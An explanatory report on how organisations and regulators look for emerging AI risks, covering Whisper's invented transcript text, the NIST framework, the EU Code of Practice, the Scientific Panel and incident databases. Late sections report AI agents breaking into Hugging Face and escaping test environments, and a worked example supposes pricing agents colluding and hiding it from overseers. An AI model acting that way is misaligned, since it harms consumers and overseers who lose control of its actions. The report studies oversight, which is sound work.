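# How organisations look for new AI risks and judge whether they have the expertise to assess them

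## What scanning for new AI risks involves

Organisations that build, regulate or study artificial intelligence (AI) mostly list, test for and report on harms they already know about. An emerging risk is a possible harm that is new, or newly recognised, and that nobody yet understands or measures well. Scanning means searching regularly for early signs of such risks. An organisation that scans has to notice harms it was not looking for, and it has to know whether its people are competent to judge them. It can do one without the other. For example, an engineer may spot odd output without knowing how it would affect a hospital patient, and the doctor who would know may never see the output.

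A transcription system is an example of both problems. In 2023, researchers at four US universities ran recorded interviews through Whisper, a speech-to-text system OpenAI had released in 2022. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke, and makes it hard to speak. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Careless Whisper* that roughly 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken, and that this happened more often to the speakers with aphasia.

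### Source, event and consequence

The usual vocabulary for such a finding comes from ISO 31000, the risk management guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In Kovalevsky's (2023) account of its terms, a risk source is anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things, an event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the effect of an event on somebody's objectives. In the Whisper case, the source is a model that can go on producing text when the speaker falls silent, the event is a made-up sentence in a transcript, and the consequence is whatever happens to a person because a reader takes that sentence as real. The distinction matters because a researcher can count events quite precisely while knowing next to nothing about their consequences.

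Risk has more than one definition. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The choice matters because a company whose objective is to sell transcription could comply fully with ISO 31000 while treating the misquotation of a patient as a risk only to the extent that it hurts sales.

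The contents list of ISO's *Risk management* (2018) shows the order of work. An organisation first defines its scope, context and risk criteria, which are the standards it will use to judge risks. Assessment then has three stages. Risk identification finds a risk and describes its source, what could happen and who would be harmed. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and treatment follows.

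Setting the criteria first makes it harder to change them after seeing the estimate. But this step suits emerging risks badly, because nobody can set a limit for a harm that nobody has thought of. ISO has separate guidance on emerging risks, ISO/TS 31050, which iTeh Standards' *Risk management* describes as a complement to ISO 31000 for any organisation at any stage.

### Risks that are on no list

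A listed risk has a name, usually a test, and sometimes a limit, but many AI risks are unlisted and have none of these.

One reason is that the most capable models have no single purpose. Safety engineering normally starts from a product's intended use and then considers foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems, those made for one task, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Such a list would also go out of date. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. Workshop participants described vendors adding features faster than customers could check whether their monitoring still covered them.

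Other harms appear only after another company has built a product on the model. The developer often cannot see how the product works or who uses it unless that company passes the information back. For example, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites press reporting that doctors had used Nabla, a medical note-taking tool that another company built on OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, for more than 7 million visits. A false sentence that would be a nuisance in a voice memo could change a prescription if it appeared in a patient's record.

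Testing before release catches only some new risks, because it mostly takes place under controlled conditions and the same model can respond differently to the same input. Public incident databases, which collect reports of past harm, are also incomplete. One workshop participant complained to NIST that what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage.

### How the invented sentences came to light

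Whisper performed well on the usual measure, the word error rate. This is (S + I + D) / N, where S, I and D are the numbers of words the system substitutes, inserts or deletes, and N is the number of words spoken. The formula counts a made-up sentence as a handful of insertions, just as it counts a stutter that the system writes down too many times. If one clip in seventy gains fifteen invented words, and the clips average fifteen words each, the error rate rises by about 1.4 percentage points. That rise would hardly stand out, since Mei and colleagues later found a gap of five points between the best and worst of six commercial services on speakers with aphasia.

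Koenecke and colleagues detected text that Whisper had invented by running the same audio through it in April and May 2023 and comparing the transcripts. One speaker had said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash. The words that matched the audio stayed nearly the same between runs, while the invented words changed, even though the researchers had left the setting that controls randomness at zero.

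To find invented text, the researchers had a program pick out clips whose two machine transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the human transcript, and people then checked each one. Of 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, 187 (1.4%) had invented text in their transcripts. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia (92 of 5,335 clips) and 1.2% for the control group (95 of 7,805). When the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, race, education and other traits, the gap widened slightly, to 1.8% against 1.1%. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses any invention that appears identically in both machine transcripts.

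Severity was much harder to estimate. The 187 clips had yielded 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers sorted these by content:

| Kind of invented text | Share of the 312 transcripts |
|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% |
| False authority, such as video sign-offs and web addresses | 8% |
| At least one of these | 38% |

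One transcript, for instance, added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a speaker's description of firefighters rescuing a father and a cat. The frequency estimate comes from a count, but the 38% severity estimate is an informed judgement about the harm the text could cause. The researchers did not count people harmed or track how any transcript was used in a clinic or a courtroom.

Pauses were the main suspected cause of the invented text. Silence or very faint sound took up 41% of the average clip from a speaker with aphasia, against 15% in the control group, and clips with a larger share of silence were more likely to yield invented text. After the analysis controlled for silence and word count, aphasia itself had only a weak additional effect. In the 2026 follow-up, aphasia remained a strong predictor even after similar controls, so pauses may not be the whole explanation. Koenecke, in an article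 held by the AI Incident Database, attributed the problem more to modelling choices than to the quantity of training data. Five competing companies' services produced nothing comparable on the same 187 clips. The researchers had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the competitors, but the follow-up used new clips and also found no inventions in the competing services.

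The remaining step was evaluation, and the ISO sequence could not help because it needs a limit that somebody has already set. Koenecke and colleagues end their discussion by asking, but not answering, whether users should accept a 1% chance that a system invents something potentially harmful in exchange for accuracy on average.

### Who knew what

The people who measured Whisper could tell invented text from ordinary mishearings and could measure pauses, but they did not know what made a transcript good for the person speaking. The five authors acknowledged that none of them had aphasia. Four had a first language other than English and had seen transcription software make mistakes with accents, which was partly why they chose the subject.

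For the follow-up, the same team surveyed seven members of an aphasia group at Boston University. Six answered a question about transcript style, and all six chose the most heavily edited version, which left out filler words, fragments and repetitions. They said it came closest to what they had meant. A clinician diagnosing aphasia or tracking recovery may need a verbatim transcript, because the speech errors are evidence of the patient's condition. Some participants also saw verbatim transcripts as useful for following their own progress in therapy.

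This disagreement changes the measurements. With light tidying, Whisper made significantly fewer errors than Amazon's service on speakers with aphasia, but Amazon's service made fewer with the tidying that the six preferred. Which service is better for these speakers depends on what the transcript is for, and expertise in speech recognition is not enough to decide that.

Clinical knowledge also mattered because the results varied greatly by type of aphasia, which clinicians had recorded for the speakers in the archive. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia, a mild form, and last for global aphasia, the most severe. An average over everybody with aphasia hides these differences.

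The people affected were not well placed to report the problem on their own. Five of the seven surveyed said that speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, and all seven called invented text a concern only after the researchers showed them examples from Whisper. This makes sense, because a fluent extra sentence does not look like an error to a reader who was not there, and aphasia can make it laborious to check one's own transcript. The sample is small, and an online survey presumably reaches people with milder aphasia more easily.

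These rates are out of date because OpenAI has since updated Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 clips in December 2023, after the update, only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. The 2026 follow-up found 56 cases, a rate of at least 0.9%, and 53 involved speakers with aphasia, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before the update. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a modified version of the model, reports no harmful inventions on the same aphasia recordings, but repetitive loops on ten of them.

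Researchers have since used a harsher test, audio with no speech, for which the only correct transcript is an empty one. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a later model, Whisper large-v3, returned text for 40.3% of such inputs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same model on their own test set, and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran. The 40.3% and 86.88% figures differ so widely that the rate must depend heavily on the choice of sounds and test conditions, and neither measures how often the model invents text in an ordinary conversation. Both do show that the weakness around silence remained after the 2023 update.

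### What NIST asks for

The main general guidance on this in the United States is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has numbered outcomes for organisations to aim for. NIST released it in January 2023 and is revising it, but the 2023 text is still on its website.

Several of these outcomes deal with risks that nobody has listed. Measure 3.1, in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), calls for staff, methods and documentation to "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". Measure 3.2 adds that organisations should consider how to track risks that current techniques cannot measure well, such as the text Whisper made up in early 2023. Measure 3.3 covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems, and Manage 2.3 covers procedures for responding to previously unknown risks. NIST does not prescribe where to look or how often, whereas the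 EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists information sources.

Map 1.2 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for people from several disciplines with "broad domain and user experience expertise", and for a record of their participation. An outsider could use that record to check who took part, but not whether they knew enough. Map 1.2 also asks for demographic diversity, and that part may change because the framework now carries a notice that the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

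Measure 1.3 goes furthest. It brings in assessors who did not build the system, and provides for consulting domain experts, users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which each organisation sets for itself. A transcription company that had never heard of the problem with pauses would have no particular reason to think it needed a speech therapist, and could follow the framework without consulting one.

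## The EU Code of Practice: a written procedure for finding and judging new risks

NIST leaves each organisation to decide where to look for new risks, while the European Union has a more detailed procedure. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks, with a statement from the independent experts who chaired the drafting.

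Companies can choose not to sign the Code and show in some other way that they comply with the law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The chapter deals with systemic risks. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow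 it.

A signatory first writes a safety framework, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done before the Code existed. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the risks, then accepts or reduces them. It repeats this full cycle when it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold, for instance after a near miss. Between cycles it runs lighter tests and monitors the model in use.

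### From a long list to a short one

Under Measure 2.1, a developer begins its search for new risks by listing those that its model could cause and that might be systemic. It works from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, threats to economic security and concentration of power.

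The developer has to consider general research, what it knows about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it or published. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises these companies.

Next, the developer analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The analysis of a risk's nature covers the three legal conditions above and six features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, such as how fast it could materialise and how hard the damage would be to reverse. Sources include a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the setting in which people use it. One of the listed tendencies is "hallucinating", which the Whisper researchers measured. The developer then decides which risks on its list are systemic.

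Four risks are always included, whatever the analysis shows. Appendix 1.4 lists them:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or to cause accidents of these kinds;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

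The developer then writes risk scenarios for each risk it has identified, under Measure 2.2. This order is awkward for new risks, because the developer decides whether a risk is systemic before anyone has to write down how the harm would happen. When a harm is unfamiliar, working through a scenario may be the best way to find out whether it is serious.

### Where a developer looks, and how it judges what it finds

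Measure 3.1 gives eight methods for gathering information that is not tied to one model:

- web searches, including the techniques investigators use on open sources;
- reviews of the research literature;
- market analyses, for example of what competing models can do;
- reviews of training data, for example for signs of tampering;
- reviews of past incidents and incident databases;
- forecasts of general trends, such as computing power and energy use;
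- interviews with experts, or expert panels;
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups.

The Code introduces the list with "such as" and joins its items with "and/or", so a developer could rely on web searches and literature reviews without ever speaking to an expert or a member of the public. The breadth and depth of the search must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which assumes that the developer already has some idea of the risk. A developer that has found little about an unfamiliar harm could reasonably but wrongly decide that a brief search is enough.

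Measure 3.2 also requires the developer to test the model itself. The tests must be at the state of the art or better, and must include open-ended testing meant to bring out "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Open-ended testing is useful because a test with a fixed scoring rule can hide a new fault, as the word error rate hid the sentences that Whisper invented. But the Code requires it for each systemic risk that the developer has already identified, and no measure provides for exploring a model without a particular risk in mind. A tester looking for cyber-attack skills may well notice something unrelated, and the developer should then take it into account in its next round of Measure 2.1.

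Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. The format is open, so the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a position on a grid ("unlikely" and "high impact"), or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. For a new risk, a word may be all the evidence supports. But a word like "moderate" doesn't show whether the estimate is weaker on probability or on severity, which was the weaker part in the Whisper study.

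After release, the developer monitors the model under Measure 3.5, which lists eleven example methods. Several gather information directly from people, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, payments for finding flaws, and regular dialogue with affected stakeholders. Others use the company's own information, such as privacy-protecting logs, breaches of its usage rules, and model reasoning that outsiders cannot see. The rest are monitoring of public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware; evaluations run by the wider community; and support for academic research.

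The developer must consider these methods but can choose among them. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

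A developer that sells its own products built on the model has to monitor the model in those products, but it doesn't have to do so for products that other companies build, such as the medical note-taking tool based on Whisper.

### The acceptance test

Measure 4.1 covers what the ISO vocabulary calls risk evaluation. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It then explains why a model in a given tier is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users get around. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.

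The Code makes some allowance for harms that nobody foresaw when the developer set its limits. If tiers do not suit a newly identified risk, the developer can use other criteria, though not for the four listed risks. But it writes those criteria itself, after finding the risk and perhaps shortly before a planned release. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework and can question it, but the Code does not define how much risk is unacceptable.

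METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on this chapter (METR, 2025). The framework also assesses risks by identifying them, analysing them and then deciding whether to accept them.

### An example: agents that keep prices high

Some harms come from many AI systems interacting. Suppose two online shops sell the same phone charger, which costs each of them €6, and each lets an AI agent set its price. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each step. Every day, 100 people buy the charger from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices match.

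At €10, each shop sells 50 chargers and earns €200 a day. If one agent cuts its price to €9.90, it sells all 100 and earns €390 that day. The other agent responds, and the price falls to €6.50, at which each shop earns €25 a day. The agent that undercut gained €190 once but now loses €175 a day compared with leaving the price alone, so by the second day of low prices it has lost more than it gained.

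An agent that looks a few days ahead, or that has tried both prices, will therefore stay at €10. If both agents do, customers pay what a cartel would charge, although nobody at either shop has agreed to anything. Across thousands of shops and products, the cost to consumers could be very large.

A careful developer could list this risk under Measure 2.1. The Code's examples include economic security, and its sources of risk include interactions between AI systems and a model's tendency to "collude" with other AI systems. But the developer might not think of it if it looked only at its own logs, where it would see an agent setting a profitable price. Each developer sees only its own agents, and the two shops may be using models from rival companies. A competition economist would probably raise the problem within minutes of being consulted.

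The developer is more likely to remove the risk from its list when it analyses the risk's nature. The effect on the EU market could be significant, and it could spread through every company that adopts such agents. But a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the calculation above does not need an advanced model, since fairly simple pricing software can compare the profits from two prices. A developer could therefore conclude in good faith that the most capable models do not create this risk.

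The chairs' statement supports that reading, since they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The number of agents in use matters a great deal for pricing, but under the Code, a risk's growth with a model's reach counts only as a contributing feature and cannot make up for failing the capability condition.

There is a case for keeping the risk on the list, because more capable agents could do things that simple software cannot, such as negotiating with suppliers, coordinating across thousands of products or hiding the pattern from their owners and from regulators. The Code's introductory clauses also say it should be interpreted in a way that keeps it effective as AI changes, and refer to the precautionary principle where there is too little data for a full assessment. The outcome may depend on how the developer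 words the risk. "Pricing agents keep prices high" would probably fail, while "agents conceal collusion from the people supervising them" might pass, even if both describe the same market.

If the developer rejects the risk, it writes no scenario for it, runs no tests, makes no estimate and sets no limit. None of the four listed risks would cover it. Loss of control comes closest, but each shop can still change its agent's instructions or switch it off, and presumably wants the profits. The developer's report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks, but the Code does not expressly require a list of those it rejected. The AI Office could ask for the records of key decisions, but it might not know that it had a reason to.

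The capability condition is reasonable, because without it a handful of companies would have to assess almost every harm that any AI system might cause, including many that other laws cover. It makes sense for deciding who should pay for expensive evaluations, but it works less well for deciding which risks to monitor, because a risk that simple software poses today could become much worse as agents improve. The developer would consider the risk again in its next full cycle, but the Code has no watch list for risks that do not qualify yet.

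### Who counts as an expert

If the developer did keep the pricing risk, somebody would have to test for it. Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. It gives three indicative qualifications, joined by "or":

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
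- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field.

If the field is too new for anyone to have three years of experience in it, the Code accepts the equivalent from studying it, or from working in a field with "directly transferable knowledge". The team must also have adequate access to the model, staff, computing power and time. For most risks, the Code suggests at least 20 business days.

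In an established field, these credentials help outsiders judge someone's expertise. A doctorate in virology or a peer-reviewed paper on it means that people who already knew virology judged the work to be sound. For a new risk, there may be no experts to make that judgement. Hardly anyone can have published a widely used test for a harm that has only just been noticed, and three years' experience may be in the wrong kind of work. Someone with three years' experience of testing AI models in December 2026 started in late 2023, when most of the work was on chatbots answering one person at a time.

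The Code's substitute for expertise in new fields leaves the developer to decide which existing knowledge is relevant. For pricing agents, a computer scientist with a doctorate in language models would seem to qualify, and so would an economist who has spent years investigating cartels. The computer scientist might search the agents' messages for a secret agreement and find none, because in the example there is none. The economist would compare prices with costs and see the problem. The Code is right to require a combination of expertise, but the developer may not know enough about the risk to choose the right neighbouring field.

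Credentials still have advantages. They are easy to check, they keep out people with no relevant background, and the AI Office can verify them without repeating the assessment. The Code also calls them indicative, so a capable person without them could still qualify. For a new field, performance would be a better test. A developer could check whether a team's earlier judgements proved right, or plant an unfamiliar fault in a model and see whether the team finds it. Measure 4.1 of the Code uses a similar idea for the safety margin, which has to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but the Code does not apply it to the assessors.

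A larger gap is that Appendix 3.4 covers only the teams that run evaluations. The Code sets no qualifications for the staff who compile the list in Measure 2.1, decide which risks are systemic or write the acceptance criteria. In the pricing example, the company most needs an economist when deciding whether to drop the risk, but it could make that decision without one. Consulting affected stakeholders is one of the optional methods in Measures 3.1 and 3.5, and the Code does not say how to choose them, how many to consult or how to reach people who may not notice the harm themselves, such as the speakers with aphasia.

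### When no outside evaluator can be found

Under Appendix 3.5, the developer must run its own tests and also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. An evaluator qualifies if it has significant expertise in the field of the risk, the skill and experience to evaluate models, and proper information security, and agrees to protect any confidential information it needs. It is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management.

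A developer does not need external evaluators for a given risk if, on that risk, the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators it identifies. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify not using external evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

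This exception is a reasonable way to keep a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release. But qualified evaluators will be scarcest for the newest risks, so the exception is most likely to apply where an outside view would help most. The Code also gives no figure for how much the extra uncertainty should count, so a developer could widen its safety margin a great deal or hardly at all and still seem to comply.

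### The regulator's own lookout

Others besides the developer are supposed to look for new risks. In their statement, the chairs praised the AI Office's staff but warned that there were too few of them, and that constant urgent deadlines meant it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They called for a foresight unit of people with a strong record of technical work on the most advanced AI, to follow developments and work out what they meant for the Office. They also backed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

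The AI Act already provided for another source of warnings, a Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission planned to rely heavily on the panel's alerts to help it monitor general-purpose models from August 2025 to August 2026, the year before it gained full powers of investigation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the call for applications closed only in September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. The panel therefore could not raise alerts for the first ten months of that period.

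*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing members. Candidates need up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise related to AI or its effects, including, where appropriate, expertise in particular sectors, fundamental rights and equality. Members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

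The panel should also include one to three nationals of each EU country and of each of the three non-EU countries in the European Economic Area, provided suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

The European Commission filled all 60 places on the panel, mostly with academics, for renewable terms of 24 months. The members proposed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Their fields include model evaluation, cyber-attacks, measuring computing power and "emergent systemic risks". A panel that large can cover more fields than a single company's testing team, and its members have no product to release.

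The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. It can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model should count as posing systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel has to approve it, which means 31 people when the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request changes or close the case. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse.

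These rules suit a known danger in a particular model better than a vague early sign. An alert must include a provider's name and contact details, which are hard to supply if the harm comes from several companies' agents reacting to one another. The regulation also provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member who spends weeks following up a hunch would not be paid. Gathering evidence from outside is easier, because three members can ask the chair to arrange a public hearing, and the people affected by a harm could take part.

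So far the panel seems to have mainly given advice. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's meetings and its help with questions to companies, but mentions no qualified alert.

### Since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

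The AI Office opened three reporting channels at the same time. One lets people with inside knowledge of a provider report anonymously. Another is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The third is open to everybody, but complainants must identify themselves, and it does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A shopper who suspected pricing agents of overcharging would therefore have no direct way to complain that a developer had overlooked the risk.

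The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the role as supporting model testing and evaluation. That expertise is useful, but the job differs from the full-time scanning the chairs had in mind.

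The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and so tested several of the Code's measures. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

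In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the Code, a signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

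Some lawyers argued that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The Code is broader, as its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. However, this commitment is voluntary, and whether the Act covers models in testing remains disputed.

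On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel then helped to write further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments.

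In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the Commission needed to ask companies about AI incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she acknowledged that the companies had been sending incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, a duty to report will not be enough, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

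On 23 November the panel began to plan its own work. It discussed evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Apart from evaluations and the loosely defined socio-technical risks, these are the four risks the Code already lists. The AI Office has also invited members to propose other topics, and a risk like the one from pricing agents would have to reach the agenda that way.

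## Public databases of AI incidents

The EU's Code of Practice suggests incident databases as one source for finding new risks. They are free and cover many companies, so a developer can learn from harms that would never appear in its own logs. However, most entries begin as news stories, which limits how well the databases can warn of new risks.

Two of the best-known databases collect cases from around the world. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which scans the news automatically. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each case in the AI Incident Database.

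### From a bus crash to a database entry

The AI Incident Database belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anybody can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. They group reports about the same incident under one entry.

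By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors submit what they happen to read, though some also run keyword searches. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people read.

One recent entry concerns a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, where a passenger trial began on 9 November 2026. That morning the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit a stone wall. The six passengers and the crew were unhurt. The city suspended the service and posted a notice on its website. The AI Incident Database cites the notice, which it dates 14 November, as the report behind Incident 1825.

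In ISO's terms, the entry records an event and its immediate consequence but not the source of the risk, because the city did not yet know why the bus had hit the wall. The city promised to announce the cause, but it will reach the database only if somebody submits it.

The next step is classification. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* covers 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights. A language model reads the reports and rates each kind on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that kind, so the Toyooka crash should get that rating for physical harm. Its rating for property damage would depend on the state of the bus and the wall, which the city's notice does not mention.

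The scale measures actual rather than potential harm, so the same fault would have received a much higher rating if the bus had swerved into a pedestrian. Anyone who searches the tracker only for severe cases will therefore overlook near misses, which can be the most useful warnings.

Ten of the 13 kinds of harm come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. MIT's team added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to know what is true. Someone has to extend the list when a new harm does not fit. MIT reports that the language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises users to treat the patterns as indicative.

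### Scanning the news automatically

The OECD's monitor starts from a news service, Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what follows:

1. The monitor retrieves the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident caused harm, directly or indirectly, to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly have led to such harm.
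3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. A model writes a title and summary and records details such as the severity and the country, using three articles from prominent outlets.
5. A model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and merges any that match.

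Each entry in the OECD monitor includes the model's reason for the label it assigned. For one investment scam, the reason was that criminals had used an AI system to persuade the victim to invest, which linked the system directly to the loss.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. If newspapers report the cause of the Toyooka crash next spring, the monitor could count it twice. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. For example, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an entry based on an article about the growth of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, voices or videos of people.

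These problems can badly distort search results. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Automation makes the OECD's monitor much larger than the AI Incident Database. The OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, roughly 630 more than three weeks earlier, or nearly 30 a day. The AI Incident Database had entries numbered up to 1828 in mid-November. It added 148 from May to July, fewer than two a day. The MIT tracker has classified 1,600 of the database's entries, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*.

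### What the trends show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the reports in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares rise, some fall, and others fluctuate.

Shares are easy to misread because a category's share can fall while its number of reports rises. If reports about self-driving cars rose from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share would fall from 20% to 10%.

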